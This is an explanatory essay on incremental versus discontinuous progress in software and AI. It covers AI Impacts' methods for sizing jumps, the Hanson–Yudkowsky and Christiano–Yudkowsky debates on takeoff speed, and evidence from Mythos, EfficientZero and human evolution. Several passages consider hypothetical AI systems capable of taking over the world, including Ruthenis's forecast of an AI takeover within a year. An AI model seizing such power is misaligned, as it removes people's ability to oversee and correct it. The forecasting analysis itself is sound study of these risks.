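# Incremental and discontinuous progress in software and AI: whether large breakthroughs can be assembled from existing components

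## What counts as a component, an increment and a jump

Technology advances partly by combining things that already work and partly by discovering new ones. People who study invention disagree about how much each contributes, and especially about which produces the largest advances. Could a skilled team, with enough time and money, build the next great advance from what is already published, or must somebody first discover something new? Software is a good place to study this question because programmers build most of what they make out of other people's code. The answer matters most in artificial intelligence (AI), where it bears on whether one project could suddenly pull far ahead of all the others.

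A component is a method, tool or piece of knowledge that already works before a new invention uses it. Recombination means making something new by joining existing components. Much programming is recombination. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto says programmers are assembling software from ready-made parts more than ever. He finds AI coding agents only okay at building everything from scratch but very good at joining proven, well-documented parts.

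The word "works" in the definition leaves some room for argument. A team that spends three years getting a published but untried idea to run has used something from the literature and arguably also found something new. Whether all the components already existed also depends on the date one chooses, since every component was once a discovery.

### Designs and results

People can argue about whether an advance was incremental without actually disagreeing, because the word can mean two things. It can mean design continuity, where the new design is a small change to an earlier one, or performance continuity, where results on the task improved in small steps over time, however the designs changed.

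In a forum exchange, a commenter used the invention of algorithms to challenge Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly smooth progress. Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the list's length, n². Merge sort orders small pieces and then merges them, which takes roughly n log₂ n steps. For a million items, bubble sort needs about a trillion steps and merge sort about 20 million, and no series of small adjustments leads from one formula to the other.

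Christiano replied that such jumps were rare even in small research communities, if performance is measured on problems of a size people can actually run. Researchers usually reach a decent algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. The commenter mostly agreed, saying that performance is "much more continuous in time" than ideas are, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. The commenter made one exception, for the early period when a field goes from nothing to a decent algorithm, and left open whether advanced AI would have such a period.

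The history of sorting mostly supports the concession. On a list of ten items, merge sort saves only about two thirds of the steps, so it is worth little until people have long lists and machines to hold them. By Donald Knuth's account, which the commenter cited, the US census of 1890 already used radix sorting (sorting digit by digit) with both machines and clerks, and a machine that merged ordered stacks of cards existed by 1938. In 1945 John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort and Konrad Zuse independently wrote down an insertion sort, one of the slow n² methods, so computers had no long history of slow sorting before merge sort.

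Designs and results can therefore combine in four ways. Three of the examples below come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical trends by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The example of GANs (generative adversarial networks, a kind of neural network that produces images) comes from the essay *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019).

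| Designs | Results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Small steps | GANs, 2014–2018: each paper made minor improvements to the last and used more computing power |
| Sharp breaks | Small steps | Telecommunications, 1840–2015: fibre replaced copper, yet capacity multiplied by distance never leapt ten years ahead of its trend |
| Small changes | A jump | First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919: a modified wartime bomber put the speed of crossing 351 years ahead of trend |
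| Sharp breaks | A jump | Nuclear weapons, 1945: fission put explosive energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of trend |

A common pattern helps explain the telecommunications case. A new design often starts out worse than the one it will replace, as early firearms did compared with crossbows, and the two perform similarly by the time the new one overtakes the old.

Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could first fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping. The record speed then jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner, reflecting sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes. Someone could have seen the jump approaching by following aeroplanes, but not by following only ships.

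### Sizing a jump in years

A discontinuity is an advance that puts a measure of progress well above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures its size in years. For each new record, the researchers estimate the average yearly progress up to the previous record, calculate how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

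Many technologies grow by a percentage each year and not by a fixed amount, and then the sum needs logarithms. If a measure goes from *a* to *b* after *t* years, on a trend that grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

years ahead of trend = ln(*b*/*a*) / ln(1 + *g*) − *t*.

If a measure grows 2% a year and then gains 50% at once, so that *t* is zero, the jump equals ln 1.5 / ln 1.02 = 0.405 / 0.0198, or about 20 years of progress. With the trend drawn as a straight line that adds two units a year to a present value of 100, the same gain would equal 25 years.

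AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) gives the ratings of chess programs as an example of a discontinuity, because they jumped by a bit over five years of progress in 2007. In its historical investigation, however, AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years and finds none in chess.

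The choice of curve can matter far more than it does in the 2% example. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But those warships also fit a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a definite date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The estimates differ because the hyperbola would have led an observer in 1858 to expect much more growth.

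AI Impacts points out that, because its method subtracts the elapsed years, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress overnight shows no discontinuity. That progress would still be extremely lumpy. Lumpiness is the extent to which total progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson, who made the term prominent in arguments about AI, speaks of progress that arrives in fewer and larger packages. A measure can also have a discontinuity without being lumpy. For example, a single twelve-year jump in a two-century trend is a discontinuity by AI Impacts' rule, but it accounts for very little of the total progress.

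AI Impacts also leaves out firsts. The first scooter of a given brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress because the trend until then was flat. AI Impacts argues that when a first matters, some broader measure with a history of progress should jump too. For example, an AI with a new trait that transformed the economy would cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit. This seems right for most inventions, but it is less reassuring for AI, where the important ability could be one that nobody had thought to track. The group also acknowledges that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

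### Which measure, and who is watching

AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, including cotton ginned per worker per day, injuries to workers and the value of cotton. It estimates a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds ginned per person per day but doubts that there was a large jump in cost. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead by weight but did not clearly improve on older explosives by cost, although the evidence on cost is weak. A planner might reasonably care about either measure, because weight limits what a single aircraft can carry and cost limits how much a government can afford to drop.

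The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of trend for short messages. But it took sixteen hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put the model roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI could not say how large the advance was in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search,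 and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

How people judged Mythos also depended on which version they tested. An early internal version scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only two or three months ahead of trend, and people who compared the two saw nothing remarkable. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger, and only that version stands out on the graph. Anthropic's staff had both versions, so they also had a data point between the older models and the release.

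Christiano made the general point in the same forum discussion that a private project may put in twenty person-years of work before it announces anything, so its members see a series of intermediate results where an outsider sees a discontinuity. The members are better placed to judge whether the advance grew out of small steps. But a rival firm or a government that has to react can only go by the progress visible from outside, so that is what matters for its decisions.

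### Sudden and fast

Continuous progress can be fast, because a trend can climb steeply without anything jumping above it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses GANs as an example. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones, but at no point did one project leap ahead of the rest by a huge margin.

Measuring a gain in years of past progress distinguishes increments from jumps. A 50% gain is a 20-year jump in a field that grows 2% a year, but an increment of only 1.2 years (ln 1.5 / ln 1.4) in a field that grows 40% a year.

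AI's hacking skills belong to the second sort of field. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports a UK government assessment that these capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the model a step up in an area that was already improving rapidly. So there was probably a modest jump on top of a fast trend. A seven-month lead would not register on a scale that begins at ten years. But it would be nearly two doublings if the UK assessment's four-month doubling time also applied to Epoch AI's index, which is a guess because the two measure different things. Thresholds that suit ships and bridges can miss a lead that matters a great deal in a field moving this quickly.

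The same confusion occurs in arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classes, which are based on duration: a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. It also gives a definition based on continuity with past trends. Others define a slow takeoff by economic growth. A takeoff can be continuous and still happen quickly. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, they create a feedback loop. AI Impacts notes that this is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last.

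Small speedups can add up to very fast progress. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in one year, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. No single doubling would stand out as a break in the trend, but after nine years a doubling would take about five weeks.

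## The view that progress is many small parts added together

Hanson accepts that big innovations happen, but he thinks they account for only a small part of the value of innovation, and that most of it comes from many small improvements. In his view, people find these mostly by working out details in practice, and abstract theory contributes only a small fraction. Christiano also expects mostly smooth progress, but because of competition, a reason independent of Hanson's. He disagrees with many of Hanson's claims about messy systems with lots of parts, and thinks they distract from the best argument for gradual progress.

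### Thousands of small insights

In 2008 Hanson debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. Their posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), begin with an imaginary company called UberTool. It chooses a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of success.

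The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. In his view a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

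Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure differently. He argued that success depends on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to improve. A mouse helps a programmer work but leaves the programmer's mind unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would change the designer. One failed project is too little evidence to choose between these explanations, especially since Engelbart was also limited by the slow, expensive computers of the 1960s.

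### Firms and nations

Hanson accepts that a small team working in secret can sometimes transform a single product, and says the gain from a given amount of effort varies widely. But a nation's economy combines the work of many teams, so any one innovation matters much less to it. Nations also depend on sharing, so a big nation that closed its borders to outside ideas would seriously harm itself, even though a firm can do well with a secretive research team.

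Growth can be smoother when it is the sum of many small parts. Suppose a nation's output came equally from 10,000 product lines. A breakthrough that doubled the output of one line would raise total output by only 0.01%. If each line's yearly growth varied independently by about 50 percentage points around the average, the nation's growth would vary by only about 50/√10,000, or half a percentage point.

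The calculation assumes that the improvements are separate and that none is far larger than the rest. An invention that raised half the lines by 50% would raise the total by 25%, however many lines there were. Hanson recognises that some innovations are more general than others. He and Yudkowsky disagree largely over whether AI research will produce an innovation that is both very general and very large.

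Hanson thinks the same pattern holds in software. Large teams build broadly capable programs, such as an operating system full of tools, and a single innovation affects the overall performance of such a program less than it would affect a narrow one. An AI with near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy would be much closer in scope to a nation than to a single product. So he expects many people in many firms to develop it, sharing a lot with each other, with no team very far ahead. A Go program is a narrow product, and a sudden improvement in one is not obviously unusual for software.

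The researcher Carl Shulman objects that Hanson expects AI abilities and market share to be more evenly spread than they usually are in technology. Leading firms are commonly months to a few years ahead of their followers, and many software markets have one clearly dominant firm. Hanson replies that AI software contributing so much to the economy would have to be more diverse, and would therefore need more specialised companies.

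Even if progress comes from many small innovations, one competitor could still pull far ahead, for example a firm that kept thousands of small improvements secret. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that widen such gaps, including dependence on a few crucial design choices, unequal resources, and earlier wins that make later wins easier. Leaked information, shared standards and reliance on one another's products narrow them. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily by then.

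### Software as accumulated detail

Programmers have long had simple, general tools that far exceed human ability. A sorting algorithm orders a list faster than any person could, and linear regression finds the best straight-line fit to data using little more than matrix algebra. Hanson points out that these tools have not been nearly enough to produce human-level AI. Programmers solve most problems with complex combinations of simple tools, and managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. In such systems, the overall architecture matters less than the many details. He expects people to discover other general tools, but doubts that finding the "last" one would put its discoverer far ahead.

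A reader defending this view compared it to a toolbox. People can build most furniture with saws, drills and screwdrivers, without a special tool for each kind of furniture. Each tool does a narrow job, but together they cover most of the jobs involved. An AI could likewise be general without a single general mechanism.

Itemised evidence is scarce, but another reader pointed to a program that beat the best human players of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. Its developer had recorded how much each change over the final year added to its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. The total gain was about 400 points, enough to take about 91% of the points in a match against the old version. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. This supports Hanson only in part, because although no single change supplied more than about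 a fifth of the gain, the two largest together supplied about two fifths.

Hanson thinks the best evidence would be how complex strong, broad systems actually are, such as, arguably, the human brain. He argued this in 2017, in reply to the claim that a Go program with very little built-in knowledge counted against him, and conceded that neither side could easily prove the other wrong. One reader, who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky, said he would change his mind if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

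Language models have since provided something like the second. In a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky said the generality of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, refuted Hanson's expectation that AI would stay specialised. That generality does count against the idea that engineers must build a separate module for each kind of task, since a single network with a fairly uniform design can now translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects. But such a network also contains billions of numbers learned from text that a vast number of people wrote. The detail Hanson thought essential may still be there, but the machine acquires most of it in training, so one company can collect in months what he expected to need a whole industry of programmers.

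### Christiano's argument from competition

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argues that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, because it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something. He adds that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military strength nearly as much as the more powerful one. He also argues that if a project could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much six months earlier and train one that could merely transform it.

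Christiano turned this view into a forecast about growth. He expects world output to double over some complete four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The second step of the argument is weaker than the first. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier designs usually exist, but argues that a design with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also says that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

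Christiano replies that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that flying became an industry as it improved. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who studies forecasts of AI progress, he described the disagreement as one of "innovation" against "industry". Innovations usually start small because few people have a reason to work on them, and they attract money and workers as they become useful. He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had already reached that stage. Its early prototypes had quickly changed people's views of what was possible, but newer ideas increasingly improved results no more than a modest increase in model size would have.

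Competition uses up the easy gains. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only once someone tells its builders about a standard training technique. Christiano said this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the best ones, because they "have picked the low hanging fruit". In his view, a sudden improvement is most likely when a large laboratory enters a field led by a lone programmer, as he thinks happened in Go.

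None of this requires design continuity. Christiano agrees that not all technologies grow out of earlier ones. He says that in an important field, people invest heavily in a new technology while it is still worse than the old one, so observers can track the fairly smooth improvement of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. One reader of the debate cited the chip designer Jim Keller, who describes the steady improvement of computer chips as a series of separate curves, each of which runs out and has to be replaced through new ideas. Christiano's argument therefore supports performance continuity, but it does not show that a team could assemble the next advance from existing components.

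### Testing the argument

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view in EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Its average score was roughly 2.7 times that of the previous best program given the same amount of play. One outside estimate was that MuZero, an earlier program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, would have needed about four times as much play to match it. Yudkowsky said in a discussion with Christiano that Christiano's view had to "either defy or excuse" the result.

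Christiano was only slightly surprised. The benchmark was about two years old and few people had worked on it. MuZero had not been designed for it and had never held the record. A small academic group held the record with a program that learned to predict the game better than MuZero did but did not search ahead through possible moves. Christiano thought that just combining the two methods would have beaten the record comfortably. He said the result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had made a similar effort in 2020 and failed. In that case, he might have given a new project of that size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

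His explanation is reasonable, although he gave it after seeing the result. It also makes EfficientZero evidence against the view that combining existing components produces only small steps.

Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. He estimated that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and that the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, accounted for only a couple of per cent of munitions spending. He thought it was no coincidence that the country spending the most on weapons built the bomb. Yet the wider field was about as crowded as a field can be, and a small part of it produced one of the largest jumps on record.

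Christiano also estimated that Nvidia, whose graphics chips most AI laboratories were using, sold them at about ten times what they cost. Yudkowsky thought this was odd in such a valuable market. Christiano answered that the market had been small until recently, and predicted that competitors would reduce the markup and that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. But Nvidia became the world's most valuable company. This is weak evidence about sudden jumps, because chips can improve steadily while one firm stays ahead. It does suggest that competition can take a long time to close a lead, even when the rewards are huge.

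### What counts as a crowded field

Whether EfficientZero came from a crowded field depends on how the field is defined. Many people were doing AI research in 2021, but few were working on learning Atari games from two hours of play. A reader of the 2021 conversations objected that a defender of Christiano could always redefine the field after a leap. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If a small group made a sudden leap in AI using some new "Technology X", the defender could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not.

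Christiano replied that such leaps are rare however one defines them. A technology that few people are working on sometimes overtakes the best existing method at a task people care about, even one as broad as making money, but he thinks these cases make up a very small share of total technological progress. Another reader added that the comparison should include failed start-ups as well as successful ones. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, something would be wrong with Christiano's model, but if they earned 10%, their occasional large successes would look like an ordinary reward for risk.

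This reply works for technology as a whole, but a rare leap could still matter most. Yudkowsky argues that important inventions often come from a thinly funded part of a big field, and that the key advance in AI could too. Christiano agreed that his forecast assumes the opposite. He expected anything close to transformative AI to involve far more people and money than language models did in 2021, when he estimated that work on them was a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the semiconductor industry. Spending on language models has since grown enormously, as he expected, but that does not show that the money reaches every promising approach.

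Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a more basic doubt in a comment on the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He considered whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that could do scientific reasoning as well as a person without needing much computing power. That is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see why the usually small effect of innovations should be much evidence about it. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, answered that past technologies still provide a starting estimate. If about one in twenty had brought a sudden large change, he would start at 5% for AI and move away from that only for a specific reason. There was such a reason for nuclear fission, because it used entirely new physics, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. This is a sensible way to begin, but most of the disagreement is then about whether AI research still has anything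 like new physics to find.

### What would change their minds

Christiano said that a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view if it led to a big AI application. He wanted to measure both how crowded the area was and how big the application was. For example, he would have been really surprised if the EfficientZero paper had proved crucial for making robots work. Measuring the people and money in an area before a result arrives would prevent anyone from changing the area's boundaries afterwards.

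Hanson asked for a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, covering how broadly each innovation applied, what it cost, what it was worth, how large the team was and how much the team shared with others. It would count against his view if some group of AI programs were clearly more general than other software and gained more of its value from a few large innovations. Researchers could also use the data to estimate the chance that one small team could hold a large share of the world's AI power, which he has never put at zero. They would have to take care to include small improvements, because developers seldom record these separately, and a list of well-known innovations would make software progress look more dependent on large innovations than it is.

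## The view that a few ideas do most of the work

Yudkowsky thinks the design of a mind matters much more than the detail it accumulates, so a few good ideas about design could produce a very large advance in AI. He and Hanson were arguing about this ten years before their 2008 debate. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered on a mailing list, Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was very far from true, Hanson concluded that lots of little insights must matter, and that people need years of reading and experience to collect them.

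Yudkowsky answered with a new result from the biologist Allen Orr, who had challenged the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations. Orr found that the effect sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation fit an exponential distribution. Small effects are the most common in such a distribution, but the largest fifth of the mutations supply about half of the total effect (0.2 × (1 − ln 0.2) = 0.52). That is more concentrated than in Hanson's picture, but still far from a handful of mutations supplying nearly all of the effect.

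### Cascades, cycles and insights

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, described three ways a steady search can produce sudden results. One is a cascade, in which each improvement brings the next within reach. He guessed that our ancestors' skill at modelling other minds led to better models of themselves, then to language and politics, and so to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. On this account, no single improvement put humans ahead of chimpanzees. Farming likewise led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing.

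In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into the same process. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes *k* further splits on average, one split leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

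At *k* = 0.9994, the total is about 1,700 and the reaction levels off. At *k* = 1.0006, the value the team reached, the total grows without limit. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. Once it did, the radiation doubled every two minutes.

A reader objected that Fermi could predict the threshold because he had a precise theory, whereas Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of AI. Yudkowsky also called the analogy inexact, since an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same code over and over. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much improvement it expects from a given investment in intelligence, so that they could use history to rule out some of the curves. The reactor shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, but not whether AI research is near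 such a threshold.

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. He imagined creatures that evolved the ability to add 5 to things, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases covered almost everything the creatures met, so general addition no longer gave them any advantage. Someone who understands addition needs none of the special cases. Yudkowsky expects that programmers with insights of this kind into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over those without them. But calculus also illustrates Hanson's side of the argument, because engineers who know it still need a lot of detailed knowledge to build a bridge.

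### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain, which he debated with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. No other primate can drive a car even at ten times the human accident rate, although driving seems to depend mostly on sight and movement. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and much the same brains could later design nuclear power stations. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. He concludes that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can add a huge range of abilities at once.

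The size of the addition is less clear. According to Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy*, a human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, would cover four sheets of letter paper if flattened, and a chimpanzee's would cover one. The biologist E. O. Wilson estimates that our ancestors' brains grew by a tablespoonful every 100,000 years from about two million to 250,000 years ago, or roughly a quarter of a litre in total. So part of the difference is size, and AI companies already know how to make networks bigger. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, however, so Yudkowsky thinks brains would have stopped growing unless better wiring kept making the extra tissue more useful.

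Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, also objects that the great leap in understanding did not come shortly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with modern brains lived without farming or physics for most of our species' history. A chimpanzee raised among physicists wouldn't learn physics either, so both the brain and the accumulated knowledge were necessary. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success by a feedback loop in which cultural know-how favoured bigger brains and better social learning, which then produced more know-how.

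Yudkowsky allows for this, saying that the later steps needed some added "cognitive tech" but no new brain hardware, so they could happen very quickly by evolution's standards. Because the results needed both architecture and knowledge, the human case is weak evidence that architecture matters more. But it may still be a warning about AI, since people have already written down most of the knowledge, and a machine with the right architecture would not have to wait for a culture to accumulate it.

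Hanson argued from the same history that an innovator's lead depends on how easily innovations spread. Proto-humans who stumbled on a key brain innovation could not pass it to chimpanzees, because species seldom exchange genes. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how far ahead the first group can get. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs shared their improvements with one another, people could not install a better cortex in themselves.

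Christiano objects that evolution selected for reproduction, not usefulness. A search can improve smoothly on the quality it selects for while other qualities change very quickly. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at science because evolution did not select them for it. AI developers will select for usefulness from the beginning, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a similar point. Yudkowsky's first response, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, was only that he didn't see how this answered the observation that hominids got better at science so quickly.

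In a fuller answer in 2021, he agreed that progress towards generality should look somewhat different when people aim for it. But he argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, its success is still evidence about which designs are possible. A small change to an animal suited to a chimpanzee's life can lead to something that generalises much more widely. He thought Christiano was assuming a particular smooth relation between technology and impact, then setting aside the one known case of general intelligence because it didn't fit.

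Christiano also argued that if generality is so useful, designers will sacrifice speed or money to get it early, so the first general AI will be weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but he did not think it meant that a project would still need another five years to get anywhere really interesting after putting 100 times more computing power into that first system.

Yudkowsky's answer works as a reply to the claim that the human case is irrelevant, but it is much less helpful for predicting the route engineers will take, because they don't start with something like a chimpanzee. Language models became broad by learning from vast amounts of text, and they were useful for many jobs well before they could do difficult research. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that this kind of training follows a smoother path than evolution did. He called the resulting generality shallow and thought a deeper kind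 remained to be found.

### Facts that nobody has found

Christiano's argument from competition implies that people will already have found most of the facts worth a lot of money. In a follow-up to the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger discussed this using the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets", meaning important facts that few or no people know yet. Bensinger understood Yudkowsky to think that the Wright brothers had such a secret, and Christiano to think that many people could see roughly how to build an aeroplane but few bothered because the first ones would be worth so little.

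Christiano answered that the brothers did know a bit that others didn't, but that making something valuable generally takes a lot of knowledge. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said that the core research team often can't usefully grow beyond about 50 people.

Bensinger argued that nuclear weapons took rare materials, many scientists and a huge engineering project because of the physics involved. If the physics had been different, one person might have developed them in private, much as Andrew Wiles spent seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

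He also rejected Shah's starting estimate from past technologies, because general intelligence has already taken over the world once. He compared relying on that estimate to worrying that a bookshop won't have the book you want because most shops don't sell books. Shah replied that he saw no reason to think the human brain differed in kind from existing neural networks. The analogy assumes that we know which past cases are relevant, as a customer knows that a shop sells books, but researchers can't yet tell whether the next AI method will resemble the human leap or the ordinary improvement of neural networks.

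In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. He does give a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Wheeled suitcases needed no new components, since wheels and suitcases had both existed for centuries.

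Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. The long wait for a solution supports his point that fame and money don't guarantee a discovery. He noted that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to find.

### Continuous and discrete search

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argued in a 2025 forum discussion that people search for inventions differently from evolution. Evolution's search is continuous, meaning that every design is a setting of one common substrate, and small changes can turn any design into any other through intermediate designs that also work. The substrate in evolution is the genome, and the intermediate organisms have to be able to compete. Machine learning also searches continuously, and its substrate is the network's parameters,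 the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them that reduce the network's errors, and enough of these changes can turn a useless network into one that writes programs.

Ruthenis saw nothing comparable in technology. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually altering a carriage, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. Inventors had to go straight to a separate design, so their search was discrete. If he is right, the training of each AI system can be smooth even though the research that produces new kinds of system is not.

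He probably overstates how freely evolution can change organisms. Evolution can't produce many designs because the organisms in between have to survive. For example, an animal with matching left and right sides can't easily evolve a completely different body plan. Inventors have more freedom because they can spend years working on an aeroplane that doesn't fly.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, replied that smooth progress requires only many sources of improvement, each small once people have found the easy ones, rather than a continuous range of designs. He gave the example of a contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 separate innovations cut the training time by a factor of 15. The two also disagreed about whether the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was one large step or several.

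Ruthenis thought this picture of tinkering would imply that people invented cars by working on carriages and breeding horses. The inventors of cars did improve and combine earlier technologies, but horses, the best personal transport of the time, were not among them. The ancestors of the best technology for a task often don't include whatever was best at that task in earlier years. Ruthenis thinks most significant advances happen this way, when someone combines insights from different or neglected fields. He withdrew his claim that technology has no continuous substrate, and suggested that the space of ideas people can conceive might be such a substrate. He still expects human-level AI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour, and to look continuous in retrospect but surprising in advance.

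This version of the argument is compatible with building a breakthrough from existing components, but a team improving the current best system may be looking for those components in the wrong place.

Kwa accepted that new technologies often have different ancestors from the ones they replace, but doubted that this causes sudden jumps in results. He argued that cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses. Roads, ships and railways were already making long journeys faster, and he guessed that cars less than doubled the rate of improvement. Before refrigerators, people shipped natural ice from Maine, and early refrigerators worked poorly and contaminated the ice with ammonia. Of the three inventions Ruthenis had mentioned, only spacecraft looked to Kwa like a real discontinuity. These were rough estimates, but they fit the pattern of early firearms and crossbows.

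Ruthenis had also predicted that a single new architecture in the 2030s could lead to an AI takeover within a year. Kwa calculated that this would require progress to become about eight times faster, because one year would have to match the previous eight. He found that the slope on a graph of language models' errors over time had changed by less than a factor of two since the older designs of 2016. He thought it more plausible that a big innovation would appear around 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then speed up progress by 1.5 to 2 times.

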